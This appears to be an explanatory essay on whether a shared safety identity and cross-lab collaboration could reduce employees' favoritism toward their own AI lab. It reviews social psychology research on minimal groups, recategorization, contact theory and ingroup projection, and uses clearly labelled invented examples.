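# Shared safety identity and cross-lab collaboration as remedies for favoritism toward one's own AI lab

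## Favoritism between rival AI labs and what would count as reducing it

Ingroup favoritism means rating or treating one's own group better than another by more than the facts justify. It may matter for artificial intelligence because a few rival companies build the most capable AI systems and rely heavily on their own employees to judge whether those systems are safe. If employees judge their own company too kindly and its competitors too harshly, two remedies from social psychology might help: a larger group that both sides feel part of, and cooperative work between them.

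People in the field call these companies frontier labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the group. Their competitors include Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in Europe, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai in China. The largest labs employ safety staff who test models for dangerous abilities before release, study why models misbehave and help write the company's rules for deploying them.

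Favoritism could lead a safety researcher to trust colleagues too readily and accept a thin test result on their own company's model, or to dismiss a rival's warning or useful method because of where it came from. Believing that a competitor is reckless also gives staff a reason to hurry, since they may think that if the competitor will build the system anyway, their own more careful company should build it first. When staff at both companies reason this way, each company's haste reinforces the other's belief that it is reckless.

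However, lab employees sometimes support public criticism of their employer. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI companies, two current employees backed some of Coxon's claims (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The other employee was Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there. Their statements are good evidence against blind loyalty but weak evidence against favoritism, because an employee can think every lab is dangerous and still overrate how safe their own is compared with the others.

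### The minimal group experiments

The standard evidence that group membership alone can bias judgment comes from experiments that the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues published in 1971. According to Ellemers and Scheepers (2025) in *Intergroup Relations*, Tajfel planned to start with groups that had no history, contact or conflict, and then add features one at a time until discrimination appeared.

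According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, the first experiment used 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from a single Bristol school, who already knew one another to some extent. The boys estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen, and the experimenters then told each boy privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". In another version, the boys looked at paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and learned that they were in the group that preferred one painter or the other. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect* that the experimenters assigned the boys at random, regardless of their answers, and that no boy knew which group his schoolmates were in.

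Each boy then worked alone through a booklet, dividing small sums of money between two other people, never himself. He saw only their code numbers and groups. The choices made him trade one aim off against another. In a made-up example, a page offers three splits between a member of his own group and a member of the other group: 8 and 2, 12 and 12, or 17 and 22. The third split earns the most for his own group and the most overall. The second is equal. The first gives his own group less than half of what it could have had, and its only advantage is that his group gets more than the other.

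Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, report that participants reliably favored their own group and, in doing so, cared more about the size of its lead than about how much it received. Fairness also influenced their choices. But when both recipients belonged to the other group, participants gave them less in total than they gave to two members of their own, even though giving more would not have reduced what their own group received.

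The result surprised psychologists because the leading account of group hostility, realistic group conflict theory, traced it to real conflicts of interest. The boys had no such conflict, yet they already discriminated in the condition Tajfel had intended as a baseline. In 1973, Michael Billig and Tajfel tested whether boys favored their group because its members seemed similar to them in taste or eyesight. They told the boys explicitly that the groups were assigned at random, and the favoritism remained.

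Psychologists still disagree about the cause. One rival explanation is that people favor their own group out of self-interest, because they expect its members to return the favor. Ellemers and Scheepers describe experiments in which favoritism shrank, and sometimes reversed, once participants depended on the other group for their own rewards. Yet favoritism also appears when people hand out worthless points, rate strangers' personalities or evaluate creative work they believe came from one group or the other. Rating people and evaluating work are more like judging a rival lab's safety record than dividing coins is, and expected repayment explains favoritism in these tasks less well. Ellemers and Scheepers conclude that several motives operate at once and that their relative importance depends on the task.

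*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology presents its classic studies, objects to the procedure, which removed everything people normally use to divide things up, such as merit, need and past dealings. Participants who know they are in an experiment may then do what they think the experimenter wants. Tajfel and Turner had already answered this second objection. In reports collected after the sessions, only a tiny minority of participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and even they did not always conform to it. The first objection still stands, and it matters here because safety staff who assess a rival can read its technical reports and test its public models. That information may shrink their bias or give them more ways to justify it. The minimal group experiments show that favoritism can start from almost nothing, but they don't measure how large it is among well-informed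 professionals.

Later work still gives some reason to expect favoritism at AI labs. In a study by John Turner, 144 male undergraduates discussed an issue in groups of three, supposedly as a test of verbal intelligence, and then rated their own group's work and another's. Arts students, who thought verbal intelligence important, showed more bias than science students, who did not. On some measures, the bias was also stronger against a group similar to their own. Rival safety teams do similar work and care a great deal about safety. A 2017 meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, summarized by Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, found that discrimination grew when experimenters framed membership as chosen, or primed participants with loyalty, competition or the idea that the other group was immoral. Employees choose their lab, and the labs compete. Priming participants with egalitarian values reduced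 discrimination.

### Social identity and identification with an employer

Tajfel and Turner based their explanation on social identity, the parts of a person's self-image that come from the groups they feel they belong to. They argued that people want to think well of themselves, and that because groups carry good or bad associations, part of a person's self-regard depends on how their group is doing. A group's worth has no fixed measure, so members judge it by comparing their group with others that seem relevant. They therefore look for comparisons that favor their group, and sometimes create them, as the boys did with money, the only thing they had.

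The strength of the tie varies from person to person. Psychologists use "social identification" for the extent to which someone has made membership in a group part of the self, and "organizational identification" when the group is an employer. Two OpenAI engineers with identical contracts can differ widely in how much they identify with the company. One may see it only as an employer, while the other sees being "an OpenAI person" as part of who they are and takes criticism of the company personally.

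Identifying strongly with a group does not automatically produce bias. Ellemers and Scheepers find the link strongest when groups compete or feel threatened. By default, people favor their own group without disparaging the other. They are more likely to become hostile to the other group when their own group's resources, standing or distinctness seem at risk.

### Telling bias from a justified preference

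An Anthropic employee who rates Anthropic's safety practices above OpenAI's may be right. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) published grades from seven outside experts, who assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and xAI 0.65. The companies' products also seem to differ. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that a separate tracker had found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents.

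An Anthropic employee who considers xAI and OpenAI equally far behind would be fair to xAI but unfair to OpenAI, judging by the panel's scores. Anthropic scored about two grade points above xAI but only 0.38 above OpenAI.

The panel's grades are a benchmark, but they can't prove which lab is safest. The experts relied on public material and a voluntary company survey, and ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so openness affects the grades a good deal. Employees may know of strengths or failures that no outsider has seen. People can also disagree about which parts of safety matter most, and favoritism can influence that judgment unnoticed. The panel ranked Anthropic first in five of its six areas and OpenAI first in risk assessment. An OpenAI employee who thinks risk assessment matters most can prefer OpenAI without getting any facts wrong. That preference may be a considered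 view, or it may reflect a habit that Ellemers and Scheepers describe, in which people give extra weight to whatever their own group does well.

People may also join a lab because they already think it is the safest, in which case loyalty to their employer did not create that opinion. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on an online forum, suggests that AI companies may selectively hire people whose beliefs are already biased in a direction convenient for the company. A survey of current staff could not distinguish preferences people had before they joined from those they developed by belonging to the lab. Researchers would need to ask people before they joined and again some time after.

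### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Staff at lab A rate the safety of labs A and B on a seven-point scale, on which 7 is best. They give A a 6 and B a 4. Informed outsiders give both labs a 5. The excess gap is the staff's preference for their own lab minus whatever preference the outsiders share:

excess gap = (staff rating of A − staff rating of B) − (outsiders' rating of A − outsiders' rating of B)

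Here the excess gap is (6 − 4) − (5 − 5) = 2 points. One point comes from the staff overrating A and the other from underrating B. If the outsiders had also given A a 6 and B a 4, the excess gap would be zero and the staff's preference would count as justified.

Suppose the two labs run a joint safety project and the excess gap disappears. This could happen in several ways. The last column of the table adds up how far the two staff ratings are from the outsiders' rating of 5.

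| Ratings by lab A's staff (invented) | Lab A | Lab B | Excess gap | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Staff raise their rating of the rival | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Staff lower their rating of their own lab | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Staff move both ratings to the outsiders' level | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third cases, the favoritism is gone but the judgments are as inaccurate as before. The second case is a safety concern because staff who once overrated one lab now overrate two. This could easily happen in a friendlier industry if each lab's researchers became as lenient toward the other lab as they had been toward their own. Joint work could also overcorrect. If outsiders rated A at 6 and B at 4, and the project led A's staff to give both a 5, the excess gap would be −2 and the staff would no longer recognize a real difference between the labs.

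Ratings from both labs' staff would reveal bias even without outside raters. If A's staff rate A two points above B, and B's staff rate B two points above A, at least one group is wrong, though the comparison would not show which one or whether both are.

### From cooperation to fairer judgment

Cross-lab safety work, which brings together staff or management of competing AI companies, takes several forms. Labs test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a joint evaluation. Researchers from different companies write papers together. Companies belong to industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Employees leave one lab for another, and employees of several labs sign the same public letter. These activities require very different amounts of cooperation. A joint evaluation can take weeks of work, whereas a letter may require only signatures from people who never meet.

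The case that a shared safety identity and cross-lab collaboration would reduce favoritism rests on the common ingroup identity model. Open Textbooks' *Moving Others Closer to Us* (2016) explains that cooperation between groups that need each other leads their members to see themselves as one larger group, which makes their attitudes toward each other more favorable. If the model applies to AI labs, engineers from labs A and B who work on a joint test would come to think of themselves as fellow members of a profession trying to keep AI safe, and would then hold B's next release to the same standard as A's.

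The AI version of the textbook chain has to end in fair attitudes rather than favorable ones. Warmer feelings toward lab B would complete the textbook chain but could still produce the row of sixes in the table.

Collaboration may also fail to create a shared identity. Two teams may complete a project under contract and still feel as separate as when they began. Or the ratings may improve for a reason unrelated to identity. An engineer who has spent a month inside a rival's testing process knows more about it, and better information can correct an opinion even if the engineer feels no shared identity. That would be a welcome result, but it would support sharing information more than building a common identity.

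To test whether a joint project reduces favoritism, researchers would need to measure, before and after the project, how staff at both labs rate each lab, how strongly they feel they belong to a wider safety community, and how informed outsiders rate the same labs. They would also need to study comparable employees who took no part, since people who volunteer to work with a competitor may have been fairer to it from the start. No published study appears to have done this at AI companies. The evidence that joint work builds a shared identity, and that a shared identity reduces favoritism, comes from other kinds of groups.

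## Theories of how shared identity and contact reduce bias

The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio reasoned that if drawing a boundary between people can create bias, as in the minimal group experiments, moving the boundary might reduce it. They and their colleagues built the common ingroup identity model on that idea. Other psychologists agree that how people picture the groups matters, but disagree about which picture leads to better treatment of outsiders. Their theories imply different outcomes for two AI labs that both claim to stand for safety, though these predictions are inferences.

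### The common ingroup identity model

In *Reducing Prejudice*, Dovidio and Gaertner argue that the circumstances in which two groups meet change how people picture the groups, which in turn changes how they think, feel and behave toward the other group.

Four circumstances matter in the model: whether the groups depend on each other, how different they seem, what the people around them consider acceptable, and what feelings people bring to the meeting. Suppose engineers from labs A and B run a safety test together. The outcome would depend on whether either lab could finish the test alone, whether the teams use separate offices and tools, whether managers expect them to treat each other as equals, and whether the project began with a friendly dinner or a public dispute between the companies.

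The engineers could then picture the two labs in any of four ways.

| Picture | What an engineer at lab A might think (invented) | Predicted effect on bias |
|---|---|---|
| One group | "We are the test team." | Falls, because lab B's engineers now count as "we" |
| Two subgroups in one group | "Lab A and lab B are both part of the test team." | Falls, while everyone still notices who works where |
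| Separate individuals | "I am working with a dozen different people." | Falls, because lab A's engineers lose their special standing |
| Two groups | "We are working with them." | Continues or grows |

Recategorization means coming to see the labs as one group, or as two subgroups within one, while decategorization means coming to see their members as separate individuals. Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, compared the two strategies in an experiment with 360 undergraduates. Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues, in *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*, report that both reduced bias. Participants who saw one group liked the former outsiders more, while those who saw individuals liked their former fellow members less.

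In the earlier invented example, lab A's staff gave their own lab a 6 and lab B a 4. Feeling like one group would raise their rating of lab B toward 6, while focusing on individuals would lower their rating of lab A toward 4. Neither change would necessarily make the ratings more accurate.

People favor whoever they count as "we", so their favoritism should extend to outsiders they come to see that way. According to *Intergroup Contact* (Dovidio, Gaertner and Kawakami, 2003), people feel warmer toward members of their own group, help them more and remember information about them in more detail. They also remember fewer positive things about outsiders. If an engineer at lab A starts to count lab B's staff as "we", the engineer should help them more readily and be less likely to forget their careful work. However, this would shift the bias rather than remove it, since the engineer may then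 favor labs A and B over lab C.

Better attitudes may also change behavior less than hoped. Dovidio, Gaertner and their co-authors cite a meta-analysis in which White people's racial prejudice correlated only modestly, at 0.32, with how they treated Black people (a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match). An engineer could come to like lab B's team and still refuse to rely on its test results.

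Gaertner and Dovidio don't think people must give up their original group to identify with a larger one. They call identifying with both a dual identity. An employee with a dual identity would feel loyal both to lab A and to a wider safety community. However, research on race and immigration has found that majorities tend to prefer a single common identity, while minorities prefer to keep their own identity within the larger one. By analogy, staff at a large, prominent lab might be happy to talk of "one safety community", while staff at a smaller lab might suspect that this means doing things the large lab's way.

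### Allport's contact hypothesis

The idea that cooperation improves relations between groups is older than the model. In a passage from *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) quoted in Tufts University's *Intergroup contact*, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact between members of different groups reduces prejudice if they have equal status and are pursuing common goals. He expected a much larger effect if law, custom or the local atmosphere supported the contact, and if it led people to see their common interests and common humanity.

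Psychologists usually list four conditions in Allport's contact hypothesis, and *Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew, 1998) explains each one. Equal status means that neither group ranks above the other in the situation and that both groups see it that way. Common goals require the groups to work actively toward the same result, as a sports team does when it tries to win. Cooperation means that the groups need each other to reach the goal and are not competing over it. Support from authorities, law or custom makes friendly behavior toward the other group normal and acceptable.

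A joint safety project could meet these conditions for a few weeks. The labs would not have equal status if lab A's engineers designed and ran every test while lab B's only supplied access to a model. Cooperation would be fragile because the companies would still be competing for customers and staff. If lab A's chief executive approved the project but publicly belittled lab B the same month, employees would have reason to doubt that their leaders supported it.

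Pettigrew objects that Allport specified when contact should work but not how or why. Researchers had also kept adding conditions, including a common language, voluntary participation and a prosperous economy. Pettigrew warns that with enough conditions, the hypothesis would hardly ever predict that contact reduces bias, although studies usually find that it does.

The common ingroup identity model is one explanation of how contact works. Dovidio, Gaertner and Kawakami argue that cooperation, equal status and egalitarian norms create a shared identity, which then improves attitudes. Allport had come close to this idea when he wrote that putting members of different groups side by side at work may help somewhat, but helps more if they "regard themselves as part of a team".

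If the model is right, a joint project that meets all of Allport's conditions but leaves the engineers thinking in terms of "us" and "them" should reduce bias less than one that changes how they see the groups. Shared goals without joint work should also have little effect. Dovidio and colleagues report that common goals may matter less than Allport thought when groups do not also cooperate. For example, two labs can publish almost identical statements about building AI safely without their employees ever needing each other.

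Contact can also reduce bias without a shared identity. Pettigrew lists four processes: people learn about the other group, adjust their attitudes to match their new behavior, form emotional ties, and reappraise their own group. The last process could be especially useful to people who overrate their employer. An engineer at lab A who sees lab B handle safety incidents well by a different method may realize that lab A's method is only one option. That could lower an inflated rating of lab A even if the engineer never saw the two labs as one group.

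### Getting to know people as individuals

Marilynn Brewer and Norman Miller argued in 1984 that contact should make group membership less prominent. People who meet as representatives of their groups tend to see each other through stereotypes, but if they exchange personal information instead, they can respond to each other as individuals. Miller later explained that such exchanges build trust, reduce anxiety and break down the impression that all members of the other group are alike. In an article on reducing prejudice at work, Miller and his co-authors name comparing oneself with the other person, self-disclosure and empathy as the three components of this process.

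The approach is more practical than building a shared identity because no one has to adopt a new loyalty or agree on what the larger group stands for. It also fits how people usually meet, since Pettigrew notes that they seek out others with similar interests and status. He considers friendship important enough to add the opportunity to become friends to Allport's four conditions. Safety researchers at rival labs may have studied under the same professors and may worry about the same technical problems, so they would have plenty to talk about besides their employers.

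Brewer and Miller's theory implies that, after a joint project, engineers at lab A would judge people at both labs case by case. They would credit careful work by engineers at lab B and stop excusing sloppy work just because a colleague at lab A did it. But their opinion of lab B as a company might hardly change. A company's safety record also depends on its deadlines, rules and executives, and a friendship with one of its engineers reveals only part of that.

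### Keeping group membership visible

Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown focused their 1986 criticism on whether a good impression of one person generalizes to that person's group. If an engineer at lab A gets to know someone from lab B purely as an individual, the good impression has no clear connection to lab B. The engineer may also decide that this person is an exception. Dovidio and Gaertner describe this as subtyping, in which people put a group member who does not fit the stereotype into a separate category and keep the stereotype unchanged.

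Hewstone and Brown therefore wanted people to meet openly as members of their groups. They recommended giving each group a distinct role that the other needs, so that both can take pride in their own contribution and recognize what the other does better, an approach psychologists call mutual differentiation. In a joint project, lab A's team might study a model's internal workings while lab B's team tests it for dangerous abilities, and each would need the other's findings to interpret its own. Afterwards, lab A's staff might still think their own lab better at studying models' internals but concede that lab B is better at testing. On this theory, they would also hold that opinion of lab B's testers in general, including those they had never met.

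Contact with individuals changes people's views of a group most when those individuals seem typical of it, but Pettigrew points out that the people most likely to mix with outsiders are often atypical. The employees who volunteer to work with a competitor may be the ones most critical of their own company. Lab A's staff could enjoy working with volunteers from lab B and still conclude that the rest of lab B is nothing like them.

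Gaertner and Dovidio accept part of Hewstone and Brown's argument. Their trade-off hypothesis is that visible group boundaries may produce less warmth toward the people in the room but help that warmth spread to the rest of their group. A dual identity might therefore improve opinions of lab B as a whole more than a single identity would. Miller also came to agree that some awareness of group membership is necessary, though he thought most real situations already supplied enough reminders. In a cross-lab project, company laptops and confidentiality agreements would probably be sufficient reminders.

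Pettigrew suggests using the strategies in sequence. People would first get to know each other as individuals, while they are still anxious. Their group memberships would then become prominent, so that good impressions of individuals could spread to their groups. Eventually the two groups might see themselves as one, though he warns that many never reach this stage. A joint evaluation that lasts a few weeks could easily end before its participants reach it.

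### The need to feel distinct

Brewer later gave a reason why a larger identity may fail to take hold. In *The Social Self* (1991), she proposed that people need both to be like others and to be different from them. Under her theory of optimal distinctiveness, people avoid seeing themselves as too individual or as part of something too inclusive. They identify most strongly with groups that meet both needs by giving them company and setting them apart from outsiders. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Sense of Belonging*, people attach themselves to groups in search of trust and security.

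"The AI safety community" could be too broad to satisfy the need for distinctiveness. It may include university researchers, government officials and staff at many companies who disagree on many issues. A narrower group, such as people who test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, might attract stronger loyalty.

In Brewer's theory, as summarized in *Optimal Distinctiveness Theory*, how distinctive an identity feels also depends on whom people are comparing themselves with at the time. At a large technology conference, two safety researchers from rival labs may feel that they have a lot in common because few others there do their job. In a joint safety project, everyone does that job, so it no longer distinguishes them, and they may become more conscious of their employers. The theory thus implies that a shared safety identity could be weakest in the projects meant to build it.

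Pressure to identify with the larger group could increase bias. Dovidio, Gaertner and their co-authors note that emphasizing the similarity or overlap between two groups can make members want to reassert their differences, especially members who identify strongly with their original group. Two labs that both build their reputation on safety already struggle to distinguish themselves from each other, so the most devoted employees at each might respond to talk of unity by looking harder for faults in the other lab.

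### The quarrel over who represents the larger group

In 1999, Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel proposed that a shared identity can itself create conflict. *Superordinate identities and intergroup conflict* (Wenzel, Mummendey and Waldzus, 2007) gives the example of natural and social scientists. Both belong to the larger group of scientists, so they compare themselves by how closely each fits the idea of a true scientist. Each side tends to imagine a true scientist as someone who works as it does, and so sees the other's different methods as a failure to meet the standard for science. Psychologists call this ingroup projection, because people project the traits of their own group onto the larger one.

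Researchers can measure projection by asking people to rate their own group, the other group and the larger group on the same list of traits. Wenzel and colleagues compare the ratings with a distance formula:

distance = √[(difference on trait 1)² + (difference on trait 2)² + …]

The closer a person's ratings of a group are to their ratings of the larger group, the more typical they consider the group. In the following invented example, AI lab employees rate two traits from 1 to 7, and "a responsible AI lab" stands for the larger group.

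| Invented ratings | Cautious about releasing models | Open about its methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A, according to both labs' staff | 6 | 3 |
| Lab B, according to both labs' staff | 3 | 6 |
| A responsible AI lab, according to lab A's staff | 6 | 4 |
| A responsible AI lab, according to lab B's staff | 4 | 6 |

Lab A is 1 point from its own staff's ideal, and lab B is about 3.6 points from it. For lab B's staff, the distances are reversed. The two staffs agree completely about what each lab is like, but each concludes that its own lab is the responsible one. Better information about the other lab would not settle this, because they disagree only about the standard.

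Across 26 studies, Wenzel and colleagues found that people who saw their own group as more typical of the larger group had a moderate tendency to view the other group less favorably. Most of this evidence is correlational, so the dislike could have come first. But in a small experiment, some Germans had to argue that Germany was more typically European than Britain, while others argued that both countries were typical. Those who argued that Germany was more typical then showed more bias against the British.

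The theory challenges Gaertner and Dovidio's hopes for dual identity. Wenzel and colleagues expect projection to be strongest among people who identify with both their own group and the larger one. An employee who is proud of lab A and deeply committed to AI safety cares about what counts as safe and wants lab A to be the model. A campaign to strengthen the shared safety identity at both labs could therefore lead each lab's staff to complain more loudly that the other is not a real safety lab. Complaints from one lab could also provoke more from the other. When psychology students heard that economics students considered themselves the more typical students, those who identified strongly with psychology made stronger claims for their own group.

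Wenzel and colleagues also describe a Santa Claus World Conference where the Finnish delegation claimed that only the Finns represented the true Santa. Other delegates wanted to excommunicate them.

A review by researchers outside this group, *The Psychological Effects and Influencing Factors Of Common Ingroup Identity* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024), found that a common identity often reduces prejudice but can also lower trust and increase hostility, depending on factors such as the groups' status and how they are brought together.

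Projection takes a different form when people think badly of the larger group. When researchers asked Germans to think about Europe's negative side, those who identified more strongly with Germany saw it as less typical of Europe. Similarly, employees who believe AI companies are generally reckless might describe the rival lab as a typical AI company and their own as the exception.

Wenzel and colleagues offer several ways to reconcile their theory with Gaertner and Dovidio's, one of which depends on whether the larger group fully contains the two smaller ones. In a study of chemistry and biology students, chemistry students strongly projected their own group's traits onto natural science students, a group that includes all chemistry and biology students everywhere. Their projection onto students at their own university, which includes only some of each, was not significant. "Responsible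 AI labs" would fully contain both labs and invite an argument over which is the better example. A professional identity such as "researchers who study models' internal workings" would include some employees from each lab and many people from neither, so it might bring rivals together with less of that argument.

The conflict should also shrink if people believe that the larger group needs different kinds of members. Germans who were asked to think about Europe's diversity saw Germany as less typical of Europe, relative to Poland, than did Germans who were asked to think about Europe's unity. In *Ingroup Projection as a Challenge of Diversity*, Wenzel, Waldzus and Steffens focus on this more complex view of the larger group and on consensus about what the group stands for. A complex view could help lab A's staff accept that lab B's openness has value, even though lab A puts more effort into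 caution. But it could also make them too tolerant. If lab B skipped a necessary test, lab A's staff might excuse this as a different approach to safety, which would improve relations but worsen their judgment.

Agreement on the standard would be more useful for fair judgment. Mummendey and Wenzel's theory implies that groups can accept an unequal ranking as legitimate if they agree on what the larger group stands for and how well each group fits it. Employees of two AI labs would therefore settle which tests and practices a responsible lab needs before anyone compared the results. Lab A's staff could then accept that lab B had done better without feeling that lab B had chosen the rules.

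## Laboratory experiments on merging two groups into one

The clearest laboratory test of the common ingroup identity model is still the 1989 experiment in which Gaertner and colleagues compared recategorization with decategorization.

### The winter survival experiment

Each session used six students of the same sex, three in one room and three in another. Neither trio knew about the other. Each trio invented a name for itself and worked on a puzzle in which its plane had crashed in the woods of northern Minnesota in mid-January. Each student first ranked ten salvaged items, including a gun, a newspaper and a can of shortening, by their importance for survival. The trio then had up to five minutes to agree on a joint ranking.

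The experimenters then revealed that another trio had been working on the same problem, and the two trios met for ten minutes. The experimenters arranged each meeting to make the six students feel like one group, two groups or separate individuals.

| | One group | Two groups | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seating | One table, with the trios alternating | One table, with each trio on its own side | Six tables, with everyone's back to the center of the room |
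| Names | One new name for all six | The two trio names | A nickname for each student |
| Task | Agree on a single ranking | Explain each trio's ranking to the other | Explain one's own ranking to the others |
| Who could win $10 | All six, if they beat another group of six | The trio with the better ranking | The student with the best ranking |

Afterwards the students rated one another from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each person and how honest, cooperative and valuable to the discussion that person had been. The table gives the average of the four ratings.

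| Condition | Own trio | Other trio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 |
| Two groups | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 |
| Individuals | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 |

These gaps can't come from one trio really being better. If it were, its members would be right to rate their own trio higher, but the other trio's members would be right to rate theirs lower, and the two differences would cancel out in the average. Familiarity may explain part of the gaps, since students had spent more time with their own trio.

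Students gave no ratings before the trios met, so the two-groups condition serves as the baseline. Students in the one-group condition rated the other trio 0.23 points higher than students in the baseline did, and rated their own trio about the same. Students in the individuals condition rated their own trio 0.41 points lower than the baseline. Both results match what Gaertner and colleagues had predicted. Unexpectedly, students in the individuals condition also rated the other trio 0.19 points lower. The gap between their two ratings was smaller than in the baseline only because they rated their own trio lower by a larger amount. The gaps in the one-group and individuals conditions did not differ reliably, so neither approach proved better at reducing favoritism in the ratings.

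The approaches did differ when the students chose whom they would want as leader in a real emergency. Two of the five other students belonged to a student's own trio, so unbiased students who did not vote for themselves would have picked a member of their own trio 40 percent of the time. The actual figure was 37 percent in the one-group condition, 53 percent in the two-groups condition and 54 percent in the individuals condition. Gaertner and colleagues suggest that students in the individuals condition had never seen the other trio's members work as part of a group, so they felt surer of their own trio's members, whom they had seen do so. A safety researcher deciding whose test results to rely on is doing something closer to choosing a leader than to rating someone's likability, and only the one-group condition reduced favoritism in the choice of leader.

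The experiment can't show which part of the one-group treatment mattered. Only students in that treatment learned before the ratings that they had won, and only they stood to win money together with the other trio. Either could have raised their ratings of the other trio. Gaertner and colleagues reply that the pleasure of winning should also have raised students' ratings of their own trio, and it did not. They also cite an earlier experiment in which two trios always cooperated and only the seating varied. Students in alternating seats felt more like one group and showed less favoritism when voting for a leader, though the difference in how much they liked each other was less clear.

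Even with the full set of changes, only about 72 percent of students in the one-group condition said the meeting had felt like one group. Within that condition, students who felt this more strongly showed less favoritism, but the correlation was −0.18, so the feeling accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in favoritism.

The experimenters also told the six students in the one-group condition that they were competing with another group of six in a different building. The treatment may therefore have replaced one rivalry with another, but the experimenters did not ask the students what they thought of their supposed opponents. Similarly, if the leaders of labs A and B presented a joint safety project as a way to stay ahead of lab C, their engineers might come to judge each other more kindly and lab C more harshly.

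### Whether cooperation works through a feeling of being one group

In the 1989 experiment, the students who felt like one group were also the ones who cooperated. To separate these two factors, Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1990), in *How Does Cooperation Reduce Intergroup Bias?*, again brought two trios together, but independently varied whether the trios cooperated and whether other circumstances suggested one group or two.

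When the trios did not cooperate, students in the one-group version showed less favoritism than those in the two-groups version. A shared identity can therefore reduce favoritism even without joint work. In the two-groups version, cooperation made students feel more like one group and reduced their favoritism.

But cooperation might have reduced favoritism for some other reason. For example, students may simply have found the other trio helpful. To check, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In simplified form, it uses two equations:

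one-group feeling = a × cooperation + other influences

favoritism = b × one-group feeling + c × cooperation + other influences

Here, a is the amount by which cooperation strengthens the feeling of being one group, and b is the amount by which favoritism changes with that feeling among students who had the same level of cooperation. The effect of cooperation on favoritism through that feeling is a × b, and c is its effect by any other route.

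Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperation raises participants' feeling of being one group by 1.5 points, and that each additional point goes with 0.2 points less favoritism. If cooperation reduces favoritism by 0.4 points in total, the feeling accounts for 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 points, or three-quarters of the reduction.

Gaertner and colleagues found that how students pictured the groups explained the fall in favoritism, and that seeing one group worked mainly by making former outsiders more attractive. The weak point in any such analysis is the link from seeing one group to showing less favoritism, because experimenters can decide which trios cooperate but not how much each student feels part of one group as a result. A student who happens to like the other trio may therefore say that everyone felt like one group, and the analysis would then treat a result of liking as its cause. Among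 the trios that did not cooperate, the experimenters did change how students saw the groups, and favoritism fell. This provides some protection against the error and makes the explanation plausible for the cooperating trios too, but does not prove it.

In 1999, Gaertner and colleagues separated two parts of cooperation, interacting with the other group and sharing its fate. Interaction reduced bias in the ratings. This is encouraging for rival companies, because their engineers can discuss a technical problem far more easily than the companies can share profits and losses.

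### Effects on what people do

Giving someone a higher rating requires no sacrifice, so researchers have also tested whether a shared identity leads people to do more for former outsiders. Dovidio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers first told participants that they were "overestimators" or "underestimators", then led them to see the two groups as one or as separate. Each participant later heard a recording of someone who was too ill to finish an important project and needed someone to put up posters to recruit volunteers.

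| Average number of posters participants agreed to put up | For a member of their original group | For a member of the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 4.83 | 2.25 |
| One group | 3.08 | 3.92 |

The bias against the other group disappeared, but participants in the one-group condition did not offer more help overall. The average of the two figures is 3.54 posters in the two-groups condition and 3.50 in the one-group condition, so the additional help for the other group was offset by less help for the original group. Similarly, a safety researcher has limited time to check other people's work, and time spent on lab B's results may reduce the time available for lab A's.

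Dovidio and colleagues also report an experiment outside a University of Delaware football game. Black and White interviewers wore a hat from one of the two competing universities and asked fans to answer questions about food. White fans agreed to talk to a Black interviewer 59 percent of the time when the hat was from their own university and 36 percent when it was from the other. With White interviewers, the figures were 44 and 37 percent, not a significant difference. A shared loyalty thus affected behavior outside the laboratory, though the favor was small and the sample included too few Black fans to show how they responded.

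Another experiment in the same chapter is closer to the problem of companies racing each other. In 1984, Roderick Kramer and Marilynn Brewer had college students and other residents of the same city draw on a shared resource. When it ran low, participants encouraged to think of themselves as residents of one city did more to conserve it than those thinking of themselves as students or non-students.

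### When a shared identity increases favoritism

The trios in the winter survival experiment had existed for only a few minutes, so their members gave up little by joining a larger group. In *Subgroup Relations*, Hornsey and Hogg (2000) studied groups that meant more to their members, namely humanities students and math-science students at the same university. In an experiment with 178 participants, they varied whether the task drew attention to being a university student, to the two fields of study, to both, or to neither.

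Participants favored their own field most when the task emphasized only that everyone was a university student, and least when it emphasized both the university and the fields. Hornsey and Hogg found the same pattern in another experiment with 135 participants.

Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg propose that people favor their own group to restore a difference that the larger identity seems to erase. Crisp, Stone and Hall (2006), in *Recategorization and subgroup identification*, tested who reacts this way. In three experiments, merging the groups into a larger one increased bias only among people who were highly committed to their original group. In a fourth experiment, keeping the original groups visible within the larger one prevented the increase and produced the lowest bias overall.

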